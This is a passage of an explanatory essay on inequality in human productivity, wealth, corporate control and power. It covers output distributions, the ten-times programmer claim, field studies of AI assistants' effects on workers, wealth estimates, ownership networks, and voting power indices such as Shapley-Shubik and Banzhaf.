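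Counts of output can be skewed even without this kind of selection. Marritt cites Colby Kennedy Nesbitt, who points out that home runs and publications cannot fall below zero, have no upper limit and depend on opportunity as well as ability. Two equally good hitters will have very different totals if one plays fifteen seasons and the other plays two. When analysts replace home runs with slugging percentage, the average number of bases a player gains per at-bat, the distribution moves closer to normal.

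The figures for the House of Representatives show how many very long careers can arise without differences in ability. Members served 3.42 terms on average. If every member had the same 70.8% chance of going on to another term, which would produce this average, the share serving more than 13 terms would be 0.708^13, or 1.1%. That is about 100 of the 8,976 members. A normal curve predicts 13 such members, and the actual number is 173. Luck alone can therefore account for more than half of the very long careers. The rest could reflect talent, safe seats or the advantages of holding office, but the number of terms isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

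Supervisors' ratings of performance often look bell-shaped, but Marritt argues that this could also be an artefact. He simulated a firm that hires one in five of 1,000 applicants each year for five years, dismisses its weakest 5% annually and loses some of its best people to competitors. He assumed that ability was normally distributed among the applicants. It soon stopped being normal among the staff, but their ratings still looked roughly normal because about half the variance in such ratings is random error, which hid the true shape. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it shows that bell-shaped ratings are weak evidence that performance is normally distributed.

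### Which skewed distribution fits

Five years after the power-law paper, Aguinis helped to revise its conclusion. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared how well seven distributions fit 229 samples with about 625,000 people. Besides researchers and film directors, the samples included bank tellers, grocery checkers and call-centre staff. In 75% of the samples, the best fit was a distribution with an exponential tail, which is thinner than a power law's.

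In an exponential distribution, the number of people above a threshold falls by the same factor each time the threshold rises by a fixed amount. If average output is 10 units, the number falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every extra 10 units. In a power law, the number falls by a fixed factor each time the threshold doubles, so extreme producers are much more common. The share of total output that comes from the top 10% of workers differs greatly between these distributions.

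| Distribution of output | Share produced by the top 10% |
|---|---|
| Normal, SD 19% of the mean | 13% |
| Normal, SD 48% of the mean | 18% |
| Exponential | 33% |
| Lognormal, SD of the natural logarithm 1 | 39% |
| Pure power law, density exponent 1.5 | 99.5% |

In an example by Joo and colleagues, the output of 1,000 workers follows a power law, and the best worker produces 7.6 times as much as the runner-up. With an exponential distribution, the best of 1,000 workers would typically produce only about 15% more than the runner-up. If exponential tails are the usual case, records of human work rarely contain anyone far beyond all the others.

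Joo and colleagues link each shape to a process that could produce it. A power law arises when a few people have sudden, unpredictable jumps in output. A lognormal distribution arises when past success leads to more success, as when a scientist's publications attract grants that pay for further publications. Exponential tails arise when some people add more per year than others. A writer who finishes five stories a year and one who finishes two are three stories apart after one year and 60 apart after twenty, but the ratio between their totals stays at 2.5. If the two writers instead started with equal totals, and past success made one total grow by 10% a year and the other by 5%, the ratio would reach about 2.5 after twenty years and keep growing.

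The data support the shape of the curves better than they support any one process behind it, because different processes can produce similar curves. For instance, the top slice of a normal curve falls off almost exponentially. Some of the exponential tails could therefore come from the selection that Beck and his coauthors described, though this is less plausible for grocery checkers than for film directors.

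Researchers still define star performers in conflicting ways. *Rethinking stardom* (O'Boyle and Götz, 2025) reviews the field and proposes that each study specify the type of performance, the comparison group, the period of observation and the threshold for stardom. These choices affect how unequal people appear. A chemist with twelve papers could be a star in her department but ordinary among prizewinners, and a salesman with the best month in his firm might be average over ten years. O'Boyle and Götz still treat the output of stars as skewed, so the 2012 paper's case against the normal curve has held up better than its case for a power law.

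### Shockley's model of multiplied advantages

How can output differ so much when tests of simple abilities suggest that people differ by a factor of two to four? The physicist William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, proposed an answer in 1957. He had studied how many papers the staff of large research laboratories published and found that their publication rates roughly followed a lognormal distribution. He suggested that a scientist has to do eight things to publish:

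- think of a good problem
- work on it effectively
- recognise a worthwhile result
- decide when to stop and write it up
- write adequately
- profit from criticism
- submit the paper to a journal
- make the changes that the journal asks for

Shockley proposed that these factors multiply. If a scientist starts ten projects a year, gets a worthwhile result from half of them and writes up half of those results, he or she produces 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 papers a year. Being 50% better on one factor raises output by 50%, while being 50% better on all eight multiplies it by 1.5^8, or about 26.

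The model also explains the lognormal shape. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal curve. Suppose each of the eight factors has a lognormal distribution and, among a thousand people ranked from worst to best on it, the 999th is three times as good as the 2nd, a ratio typical of Wechsler's tests. If the factors are independent, few people will be good or bad at all of them, and the 999th person ranked by output will produce about 22 times as much as the 2nd. If people rank the same on every factor, the ratio is 3^8, or 6,561. Mental abilities are correlated, but far from perfectly, so the model implies a ratio between these two.

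This reconciles Wechsler's narrow ranges with wide ranges of output, but Shockley didn't measure the eight factors. Some of them have no obvious unit, so "50% better at thinking of a good problem" is hard to interpret except through its effect on output. Some also have a ceiling, since nobody can submit more than 100% of their finished papers, and ceilings would make the tail thinner than a lognormal one. This may partly explain why Joo and colleagues found exponential tails more often. The House of Representatives example also shows that totals can differ widely without any differences in ability.

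If Shockley's model is even roughly right, the ratio of two people's outputs is a poor guide to the ratio of their abilities. A scientist who publishes 26 times as much as a colleague could be 26 times as good on one factor or 50% better on all eight. Likewise, a machine twice as good as the best scientist on each factor would produce 256 times as many papers.

### The "ten-times programmer"

Programmers often say that the best of them are ten times as productive as the rest. The claim goes back to a late-1960s study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, which compared programming online, at a shared computer that responds at once, with programming offline. According to Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, the programmers averaged seven years' experience, and the ratio between the worst and best was about 20 to 1 for initial coding time, over 25 to 1 for debugging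 time and 5 to 1 for program size.

The study's most famous figure, 28 to 1, compares programmers who worked under different conditions. An article in Communications of the ACM quotes a critic named Dickey, who traced the figure to two people solving the same algebra problem. One took 170 hours in machine language on an offline system, and the other took 6 hours in ALGOL, a much more convenient language, on a time-shared computer. After Dickey corrected for such differences, the ratio was about 5 to 1. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, analysed a much larger collection of programmers' working times and called the original figure incorrect and misleading.

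Laurent Bossavit, who devoted two chapters of a book to the evidence, complains that supporters of the claim combine studies that measured different things, such as completion time and lines of code. Steve McConnell, a well-known advocate of the claim, replies in Construx's *Origins of 10X* that the original data still show more than a tenfold difference after allowing for the flaws. But McConnell compares the best programmers with the worst, while people who talk of ten-times programmers usually compare the best with the average. People easily confuse the two comparisons. Even *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), which attacks the claim, describes 28 to 1 as a ratio of top performers to average ones.

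Prechelt had programmers solve one problem in seven languages, and *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) reports the times for those who used Java. The fastest took 3.8 hours and the slowest 63, a ratio of 17. The middle half took between 7.25 and 18.5 hours, a ratio of 2.55. The median must also lie in that range, so the fastest programmer was between 1.9 and 4.9 times as fast as the median one, too little to be a "ten-times programmer" in the popular sense.

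The ratio of worst to best also grows with the size of the group. If programmers' times follow a lognormal distribution in which the middle half differ by a factor of 2.55, the slowest of 12 programmers will typically take about 10 times as long as the fastest, and the slowest of 1,000 about 90 times as long. Sackman and his colleagues studied 12 programmers, so ordinary differences would be enough to produce a roughly tenfold gap between the extremes.

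*The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* reports that about half the variation in effort is within the same programmer from day to day, so some of these differences aren't between people. If the same share holds for the Java programmers, the middle half differ in their usual speed by a factor of only about 1.9. The SD that Hunter and colleagues found for highly complex jobs implies a factor of about 2.0. The agreement is partly luck, since the data come from different tasks, but both figures suggest that a good programmer is about twice as productive as a mediocre one.

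These studies measure how fast people finish a fixed task, so they can't show whether someone can solve a problem that others never solve, or chooses better problems to work on. In Shockley's terms, they hold most of the factors constant. Programmers who also differ in those factors could differ much more in the value of what they produce over a career, but the original studies are not evidence that they do.

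### How access to AI changes the gaps

AI tools could narrow the gaps between workers by helping the weakest most, or widen them if strong workers make better use of the tools. Researchers have found both effects.

*Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant followed agents' text chats with customers and suggested replies. It raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. The most skilled and experienced agents became a little faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly. If a strong agent used to solve twice as many problems as a weak one, and only the weak one improved by 30%,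 the ratio of their outputs would fall from 2 to about 1.5.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, using the model raised scores by 43% for consultants who had been below average and by 17% for those who had been above average. Graders assigned these scores, so the percentages depend on the grading scale, unlike a count of solved problems. On a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

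The gap between strong and weak performers widened in an experiment in Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly chose some of 640 small-business owners to receive a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp. They found no clear average effect on business performance. But the owners who had been doing well before the experiment improved by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly got about 8% worse. A business that used to earn twice as much as another would then earn 2 × 1.15/0.92, or 2.5 times as much. The comparison between strong and weak owners is less certain than the average result because the researchers split an already modest sample.

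The difference between the support agents and the business owners may come from how much judgement the tool left to its user. A support agent gets a suggested reply to a problem that many customers have had before. A business owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. Otis and colleagues found that the weaker owners asked for help with much harder problems. If this explanation is right, the same model could make workers more equal in one job and less equal in another.

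Everyone in the AI group in these studies had the same tool, so the gap between people with AI and people without it is the average effect, which was 15% for the support agents and close to nothing for the Kenyan owners. Both are small compared with the usual differences between workers in the same job. But these systems only advised people, who still did the work. If a system did the work itself, its owner's output could depend on how many copies the owner can afford to run. These experiments give no estimate of the gap that could result.

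## Records of wealth and company ownership

Wealth limits how many copies of an AI system a person can afford to run. It is also easier to compare than ability, because money has a true zero. But most governments don't record who owns what, so estimates of the largest fortunes involve some guesswork. Also, people who own a company don't always control it.

### How economists estimate the largest fortunes

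Death is one of the few occasions on which tax offices value everything a person owned. The estate-multiplier method uses these valuations to estimate the wealth of the living, and *Global wealth inequality on WID.world* (Bajard, Bauluz and colleagues, 2025) lists it among its sources. If 2% of people in their early seventies die in a given year, each estate represents 50 people of that age, so ten estates of $5 million suggest that about 500 living people have that much. But rich people tend to live longer. If only 1% of the rich in this age group die each year, the ten estates represent 1,000 people. *Evidence from the Dead* (Alvaredo, Berman and Morelli, 2025) offers a simplified method for places where researchers cannot work out separate multipliers for different groups, and applies it to Belgium, Japan and South Africa. Estate records also miss whatever people gave away before they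 died.

The income-capitalisation method estimates wealth from the income reported on tax returns. If shares pay an average dividend of 3%, someone who reports $300,000 in dividends probably owns about $10 million in shares. The method works badly for assets that produce no taxable income, such as a painting, the owner's home or shares in a company that pays no dividends.

An estimate of wealth based on investment income also depends on the assumed rate of return, which economists have disputed for the United States. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates feed into the World Inequality Database, at first assumed that rich and poor earn the same rate of interest on their savings. Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick objected that the rich hold more corporate bonds and private loans, which pay more than bank deposits. Someone who receives $1 million a year in interest has $100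 million if the rate is 1%, but $25 million if it is 4%, so assuming too low a rate makes the rich look richer than they are. Saez and Zucman replied that the rates do differ, but by less than their critics had assumed, and revised their own estimates modestly. Both sides still find that the share of wealth held by the richest Americans has grown since about 1980.

Surveys can ask about every kind of asset, but they rarely reach the very rich. The richest 0.001% of the world's adults number about 56,000, so a random sample of 100,000 adults would include one of them on average, and that person might refuse to answer.

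Rich lists, such as those of Forbes and Bloomberg, cover the people surveys miss. Bajard and his coauthors, who compile the World Inequality Database's wealth figures, compared their estimates for 2024 with the Forbes list.

| Region | Billionaires (database) | Their wealth | Billionaires (Forbes) | Their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 246 | $1.0 trillion | 562 | $3.0 trillion |
| North America and Oceania | 1,830 | $6.4 trillion | 932 | $6.2 trillion |
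| World | 3,514 | $13.3 trillion | 2,781 | $14.2 trillion |

The two sources' world totals are within 7% of each other, which the researchers find relatively reassuring, though they acknowledge that errors in opposite directions probably cancel out. Forbes often counts a family's fortune as one person's, which raises its total. It also concentrates on business stakes and tends to neglect diversified portfolios, which lowers the total. The two sources' totals for Europe differ by a factor of three. For some countries, including China and India, the database already relied on rich lists, so agreement there is not independent evidence.

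### How much the richest own

The latest global figures come from the *World Inequality Report 2026*, which draws on this database. *World Inequality Report 2026 Technical Notes for Figures and Tables* (Andreescu, Brassac and colleagues, 2025) defines wealth as everything a person owns, including shares, bonds, houses and land, minus debts. The table combines shares and averages from the World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality* with a figure for the top 0.001% reported by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Averages marked with an asterisk follow from the other figures.

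| Group of adults in 2025 | Number | Share of world wealth | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | 2.8 billion | 2% | $6,500 |
| Middle 40% | 2.2 billion | 23% | $77,000* |
| Top 10% | 556 million | 75% | $1 million |
| Top 1% | 56 million | 37% | $5 million* |
| Top 0.001% | 56,000 | Over 6% | Nearly $1 billion |
| Top one in a million | 5,600 | 3% | $4 billion* |
| Top one in 100 million | 56 | 0.4%* | $53 billion |

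The 56 richest adults have, on average, about 8 million times as much wealth as the average adult in the poorer half. Wechsler compared the 2nd and the 999th of a thousand people, but this would not give a usable ratio for wealth because the 2nd-poorest person usually owns nothing or is in debt.

Income is less unequal than wealth. The top one in a million earn about $248 million a year on average, nearly 50,000 times the $5,100 that someone in the poorer half earns. Wealth can become more unequal than income because people add to it for decades and inherit it.

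The figures for the very top are the least certain. Wealth data cover fewer countries and years than income data, as LSE's *Global Wealth Monitor* notes. Countries that together hold a quarter of the world's household wealth, including Canada, Brazil and Nigeria, have no usable data on how it is distributed. Bajard and his coauthors fill these gaps with a weighted average of other countries' wealth distributions, giving more weight to countries with similar income inequality. They then raise the wealth of billionaires wherever their estimate is below the Forbes figure. This adjustment can change the share of the top 0.001% a lot but hardly affects the share of the top 1%. They say the top 1%'s share could still be significantly too low, and they call their estimates unsatisfactory. Such errors wouldn't change the general picture, though. If the top 1% owned 32% or 42% of the world's wealth,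 they would still have 16 or 21 times as much as the poorer half of humanity combined.

Two of the report's conventions affect how well its figures measure power. It splits wealth equally within couples, so it credits half of a founder's shares to a spouse who may have no say in the company. It also adjusts for local prices, which makes wealth in poor countries count for more. This adjustment makes sense for comparing living standards, but buyers of computer chips pay world prices, and the gap between rich and poor countries is wider at market exchange rates.

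Average wealth in North America and Oceania is more than sixteen times that in Sub-Saharan Africa. Differences within regions are much larger. In Europe, the average person in the top 10% has nearly 200 times as much wealth as the average person in the bottom half. In North America and Oceania, the ratio is over 520. According to the World Inequality Report, the top 1% own more than the bottom 90% combined in almost every region.

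The top 0.001%'s share of wealth was close to 4% in 1995 and has grown by about half in the thirty years since. Over this period, billionaires' wealth grew by about 8% a year, or about tenfold in total, while the wealth of the poorer half grew by 3.4% a year, or 2.7-fold. These rates don't show how fast any one person's fortune grew, because people regularly enter and leave the top.

### Wealth as command over labour

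Dollar figures are of little use for comparing fortunes across centuries, since no sum of Roman money could have bought an antibiotic. The economist Branko Milanovic instead follows Adam Smith, who held that people are rich or poor according to how much labour they can command. In The Globalist's *Who Was the Richest Person Ever?* (2011), adapted from one of his books, he calculates how many people a fortune could pay each year without shrinking:

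number of people = fortune × annual return / average annual income

Marcus Crassus had about 200 million sesterces. At an assumed return of 6%, a normal interest rate in Rome before the inflation of the third century, his wealth would have earned 12 million a year. Roman citizens had an average income of about 380 sesterces a year, so Crassus could have paid that income to about 32,000 people, enough to fill half the Colosseum.

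| Person | Fortune | Average income | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Crassus, about 50 BCE | 200 million sesterces | 380 sesterces | 32,000 |
| Andrew Carnegie, 1901 | $225 million | $282 | 48,000 |
| John D. Rockefeller, 1937 | $1.4 billion | About $720 | 116,000 |
| Bill Gates, 2005 | $50 billion | $40,000 | 75,000 |
| Mikhail Khodorkovsky, 2003 | $24 billion | Under $5,800 | Over 250,000 |
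| Carlos Slim, before the 2009 crisis | $53 billion | About $7,200 | 440,000 |

Milanovic gives the incomes for Crassus, Carnegie and Gates, and the other three follow from his results. For Carnegie and Gates, he uses GDP per person to approximate a worker's pay. In a country with many children, a worker can earn well above GDP per person, and the fortune would then pay fewer workers than the table shows.

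Slim comes first because Mexican incomes were low. At the $40,000 income that Milanovic uses for Gates, the return on Slim's wealth would have paid only about 80,000 Americans. Milanovic thinks Rockefeller was probably the richest of all, because he could command the most labour in what was then the richest country. But local incomes seem the better choice for measuring power within a country. Slim could have paid about one in 250 Mexicans, while Rockefeller could have paid one in 1,100 Americans.

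Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, is the richest person in late 2026. Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026) gives the Forbes estimate of his fortune on 1 December as $890 billion. If he earned 6% on it, paid no tax on the return and hired Americans at $90,000 a year (a round figure for American GDP per person), his return of $53.4 billion would pay about 593,000 people. That is five times Rockefeller's number and more than Slim's, but as a share of the population (about one in 580 Americans) it is well below Slim's. The result depends heavily on these assumptions.

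| Change to the assumptions | People |
|---|---|
| None | 593,000 |
| Return of 3% | 297,000 |
| Fortune of $813 billion (Bloomberg, 25 November) | 542,000 |
| Fortune of $1.1 trillion (Forbes, 12 June) | 733,000 |
| Pay of $75,000 | 712,000 |
| Pay of $5,100, the average income in the poorer half of the world | 10.5 million |

Musk's fortune is also unstable. Bloomberg put it at $461.7 billion on 3 December 2025 and $902 billion a year later, according to TASS's *Musk’s wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026). He became the first trillionaire when SpaceX shares began trading in June 2026, but stayed one for only 12 days, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk was the world’s first trillionaire for 12 days* (2026). He passed $1 trillion again in October. On one day in December, he gained $12.2 billion, which raises the number of people he could pay by some 8,000,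 though his actual influence need not have changed that day.

Most of Musk's wealth is in SpaceX and Tesla shares (DW, 2026), which can't simply be turned into cash (International Business Times, *10 Richest Men In The World*, 2026). Tesla pays no dividend, so he would have to sell shares or borrow against them to pay anyone's wages. If he sold a large part of his holding quickly, the price would fall, and he would lose votes in the companies that give him much of his influence.

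The number of people someone is richer than is also a poor measure of their share of the world's resources. Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, calculates that in October, Musk could have given $90 to everyone on Earth and still been the richest person. He is far ahead of any other individual, but his fortune is small compared with the world's total wealth. The averages in the World Inequality Report imply a total of roughly $740 trillion, of which Musk owns about 0.1%, or somewhat more at market exchange rates. Governments, companies and other rich people could easily outspend him if they acted together.

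The New Republic raises offshoring and automation as difficulties for Milanovic's measure. Offshoring makes it unclear whose wages to use. Automation could make the number of workers misleading, because an owner can buy the work without hiring anyone. If a machine could do an average American's yearly work for $900, Musk's return would pay for the work of 59 million people, a hundred times as many as before. But if anyone could buy the machine's work at that price, everyone else's money would also buy a hundred times as much work, and the ratio between what Musk and other buyers can afford would stay the same. Cheap machine labour raises this ratio only if some people can get it on better terms than others, for instance because they own the machines and keep the best ones for themselves.

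### From ownership to control

A share in a company usually brings a vote and a claim on its profits. When companies own other companies, a person can control a company while having a claim on only a small part of its profits. Suppose Ada owns 51% of company B, which owns 51% of company C, which owns 51% of company D. Her claim on D's profits is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13%. But she controls all of D, because her majority in B lets her decide how B votes in C, and therefore how C votes in D.

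In 2011, Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston traced such chains among the world's transnational companies. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, explain the method. A shareholder's network control is the value of the companies it controls directly, plus whatever those companies control in turn:

N(i) = Σ C(i,j) × v(j) + Σ C(i,j) × N(j)

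Here v(j) is the value of company j, which the study measured by operating revenue, and C(i,j) is the share of control that i has over j. In the simplest version, C(i,j) is 1 if i is the majority shareholder of j and 0 otherwise. If company B has revenue of $10 billion and controls company C, which has revenue of $30 billion and controls nothing, then B's network control is $30 billion. Ada, who controls B, has network control of $10 billion + $30 billion = $40 billion.

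The formula overstates control when companies own each other. Suppose control is proportional to shareholding, and two companies worth $10 billion each own 90% of each other. Each then has network control N = 9 + 0.9N, which gives N = $90 billion, though the two companies together are worth only $20 billion. The formula counts the same control repeatedly as it passes around the loop. Vitali and her coauthors therefore subtracted the part that a company gets back through such loops.

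"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 shareholders, about 0.6% of the total, held nearly 80% of the control over the transnational companies' revenue. Its best-known result is that 147 firms at the core of the network, which largely owned one another, held about 40% of that control. These percentages are not comparable with the wealth shares of the top 1% of people, because many of the shareholders were themselves companies. Most of the 737 were large financial firms.

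The main objection to reading these figures as a measure of power is that financial firms often hold shares on behalf of others. The manager of a pension fund may cast the votes, but the savers get most of the profits and can move their money elsewhere. The manager of an index fund can't sell the shares of a company whose plans it dislikes, because the fund has to hold whatever is in the index. The 147 firms would also have had to act together to use their 40%, and a map of shareholdings does not show that they did. The bank Lehman Brothers, one of the leading holders in the study's 2007 data, went bankrupt a year later.

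The objection has limits, because fund managers vote on directors and mergers, and executives have reason to listen to anyone with 5% or 10% of the votes. In Dahl's terms, these shareholdings are a base of power. The study measured how concentrated that base is, not how much the holders influenced any decision.

The result also depends on what share of the votes a study counts as control. Abeltino and colleagues criticise the majority rule because it treats everyone below the threshold as having no influence. A method that Rafael La Porta and colleagues introduced in 1999 often uses a threshold of 20% and follows the chain of ownership upwards until it reaches an owner whom nobody else controls. At that threshold, a founder with 25% of the votes controls the company, but under the majority rule the same founder has no control. The founder's real influence depends on how the other 75% is divided,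 which mathematical measures of voting power are designed to take into account.

The later Net Control Index (Brancaccio and colleagues, 2018) measures how few shareholders are enough to dominate the market. It ranks shareholders by their control, including control through chains of ownership, and adds up that control from the top until it reaches a chosen total, such as 80%. The index is the percentage of all shareholders needed to reach that total, so a lower value means more concentration. If the top 15 out of 1,000 shareholders reach 80%, the index is 1.5%. For listed companies worldwide, Brancaccio and colleagues found that less than 2% of shareholders control more than 80% of the capital.

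This agrees with the earlier study that control is highly concentrated, but the exact percentage means little. If 1,000 small investors with negligible holdings entered the data, the index in the example would drop from 1.5% to 0.75% even though nobody at the top had gained anything. The index also doesn't distinguish a market in which one shareholder has 79% of the control from one in which 15 shareholders have about 5% each, which is the difference that matters most for whether one person or firm could dominate everyone else.

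The Network Power Flow, which Mizuno and colleagues proposed in 2023, deals with the fund managers more directly. It simulates many coalitions of shareholders, finds which shareholder decides each vote, and records how much control passes through each firm. A fund manager can therefore score highly as an intermediary without counting as the final owner.

### When wealth is a poor guide to power

The return on Khodorkovsky's fortune could have paid an army of a quarter of a million people, and he was negotiating pipelines with the Americans and the Chinese almost as a state would. Milanovic suspects that this potential power drew the Kremlin's attention. The Russian state jailed him despite his wealth. Property gives its owner power only while courts and police enforce property rights, so even an enormous fortune may be of little use against those who command them. In countries with independent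 courts, the rich can hire lobbyists and buy newspapers, but they can't lawfully buy a verdict or raise a private army.

People with equal wealth can also have very different amounts of control. Mark Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta, while someone with an equal fortune in an index fund has no vote in the companies the fund owns. An executive who directs a powerful AI system might own only a small part of the company, and most of the company's owners might have no say in what the system does.

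Public officials can have enormous power without owning much. A US president's salary of $400,000 would pay about four people at $90,000 each, but the president commands some 1.3 million active-duty troops. Joseph Stalin could direct the labour of a whole country, though he had no great fortune to sell or leave to his children. Even with perfect records, a ranking of people by private property in 1937 would have put Rockefeller far above him.

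## Mathematical definitions of power

Someone's wealth or shareholdings show what they could use to gain power, but not how much power they would gain. Game theorists and computer scientists have tried to calculate power directly, from the rules of a vote or from a model of what an actor could bring about. Some of their definitions apply to both people and machines.

### What Harsanyi added to Dahl

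Dahl measured power by how much A can change the probability that B does something. The economist John Harsanyi thought that such a measure also has to include costs. Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, described power by five quantities:

- its amount, which is Dahl's change in probability
- its scope, the set of actions that A can influence
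- its extension, the set of people whom A can influence
- its cost to A
- its strength, which is what B would lose by refusing

Suppose two managers can each raise the chance that an employee works on a Sunday from 5% to 95%. Dahl's M is 0.9 for both. One manager offers a $2,000 bonus. The other mentions that people who refuse don't get promoted, and missing a promotion would cost the employee perhaps $50,000 in future pay. The second manager gets the same result without spending anything. His threat might also be enough to make the employee work every Sunday of the year, while a single $2,000 bonus would not.

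Costs also matter for what better machines could do for a ruler. Even an autocrat whom everyone already obeys has to pay soldiers and informers and keep them loyal. If machines did their work for a thousandth of the price, he would pay that much less for the same amount of power.

With these additions, power becomes a longer list of numbers, still with no rule for weighing people against matters. What A can achieve also depends on how much A is willing to spend, so some entries are curves showing power at each level of spending. Influence usually runs both ways; an employee, for example, can influence an employer by threatening to resign. Harsanyi's *Measurement of social power in n‐person reciprocal power situations* (1962) extended the measures of amount and strength of power to groups whose members all have power over one another. Describing a group of ten pair by pair would take 450 entries,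 five for each of the 90 ordered pairs.

Money can sometimes replace such a list with one number. In the forum post *Three Notions of “Power”*, John Wentworth argues that when many people trade many things, everything has a price and each person's bargaining power is roughly a budget. But people can't buy what nobody knows how to supply. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774 despite his wealth and authority, the same year that the English farmer Benjamin Jesty protected his wife and children from it by infecting them with cowpox. Knowing how to prevent smallpox doesn't help anyone reverse ageing or prove a theorem, so Wentworth concludes that the ability to get what one wants is not even approximately a single number. He allows one possible exception, a general skill at solving problems that people don't yet understand.

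### Voting power indices

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published a formula for power in committees in 1954, before the work by Harsanyi that Rausser and Swinnen credit with bringing mathematical rigour to a subject only sociologists had studied. Shapley and Shubik's formula can express power as a single number because it covers only votes. Abeltino and colleagues place it in a family of measures that define power as the probability of being decisive.

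To calculate the Shapley-Shubik index, imagine that the voters join a coalition one at a time. The voter whose votes bring the total to the number needed to win is decisive. A voter's index is the share of all possible orders in which they are decisive. Suppose A has 50 shares, B has 49 and C has 1, and a motion needs 51 votes.

| Order of joining | Running total | Decisive voter |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
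| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is decisive in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their indices are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a different count, which ignores the order. His method is to list every coalition with enough votes to win and note which members could make it lose by leaving. Here, the winning coalitions are A with B, A with C, and all three together. Either member of each winning pair could make it lose, but only A could when all three are together. That makes five cases, three for A and one each for B and C, so their Banzhaf indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

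On both indices, B's 49 votes give B no more power than C's single vote gives C, because each can pass a motion with A's help but not without it. The result also depends on how many votes a motion needs, so it can change even when everyone keeps the same number of votes.

| Votes needed | A (50 votes) | B (49 votes) | C (1 vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 52 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

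These are Shapley-Shubik indices. If A bought one more share from B, A would have an index of 1 under the 51-vote rule and could ignore the others.

The indices also show how the power of the founder with 25% of a company's votes depends on how the other votes are divided. If one other shareholder has 51%, the founder's index is 0. If three others have 25% each, it is 1/4. If 75 small shareholders have 1% each, the founder's Shapley-Shubik index is 25/76, or about 33%, but the Banzhaf index is about 90%. They differ because the Shapley-Shubik index, which counts orders, treats every number of supporters among the small shareholders, from none to all 75, as equally likely. The Banzhaf index, which counts coalitions, treats each small shareholder's vote as a coin toss, so they nearly always split evenly enough for the founder to decide the outcome.

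A well-known application is to the Council of the European Economic Community. Under the 1957 Treaty of Rome, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Approving a proposal from the Commission took 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could be decisive only if the supporters among the others had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of the others had an even number of votes. Its index was therefore zero, though it had far more votes per inhabitant than Germany. When the Community enlarged in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 1/17 to 2/58, but its index rose above zero because it could now join the four largest members, which had 40 votes between them, to reach the 41 needed.

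In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi object that real people don't vote at random. If a million people voted by tossing coins, the winner would almost always get less than 50.2%, and the chance of an exact tie would be about 1 in 1,250. Real elections are rarely that close. If a candidate's share typically varies by five percentage points around 50%, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 125,000. The coin-toss model also implies that a tie becomes ten times less likely when there are a hundred times as many voters. Gelman and his coauthors found from American and European election results that it becomes closer to a hundred times less likely. The model therefore exaggerates the power of voters in large districts.

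Defenders such as Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover reply that the indices are meant for evaluating rules, not behaviour. People who write a constitution can't know which parties or countries will be allies in thirty years, so they have reason to ignore present alliances. This is a good reason to use the indices when designing rules, but it doesn't make them measures of actual influence. If C always votes with A, then B's votes never matter, whatever B's index is. An index of zero, however, holds regardless of alliances. Before 1973, for example, no pattern of alliances could have made Luxembourg decisive on a Commission proposal.

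The Shapley-Shubik indices of all voters add up to 1, so one can calculate the inequality of power within a voting body. The Gini coefficient is 0.327 for the three shareholders' votes and 0.333 for their power. These are almost the same, although B is near the top in votes and at the bottom in power. The indices also leave out people who have influence but no vote, such as a lobbyist, or a general who could close the parliament.

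### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that requires no votes and no other people. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an actor's actions to future states of the world. Channel capacity is a concept from information theory. Suppose an actor picks an action at random, and an observer who sees only the later state tries to infer which action it was. What the observer learns is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Empowerment is the average number of bits the observer learns when the actor picks actions with the probabilities that make this average largest.

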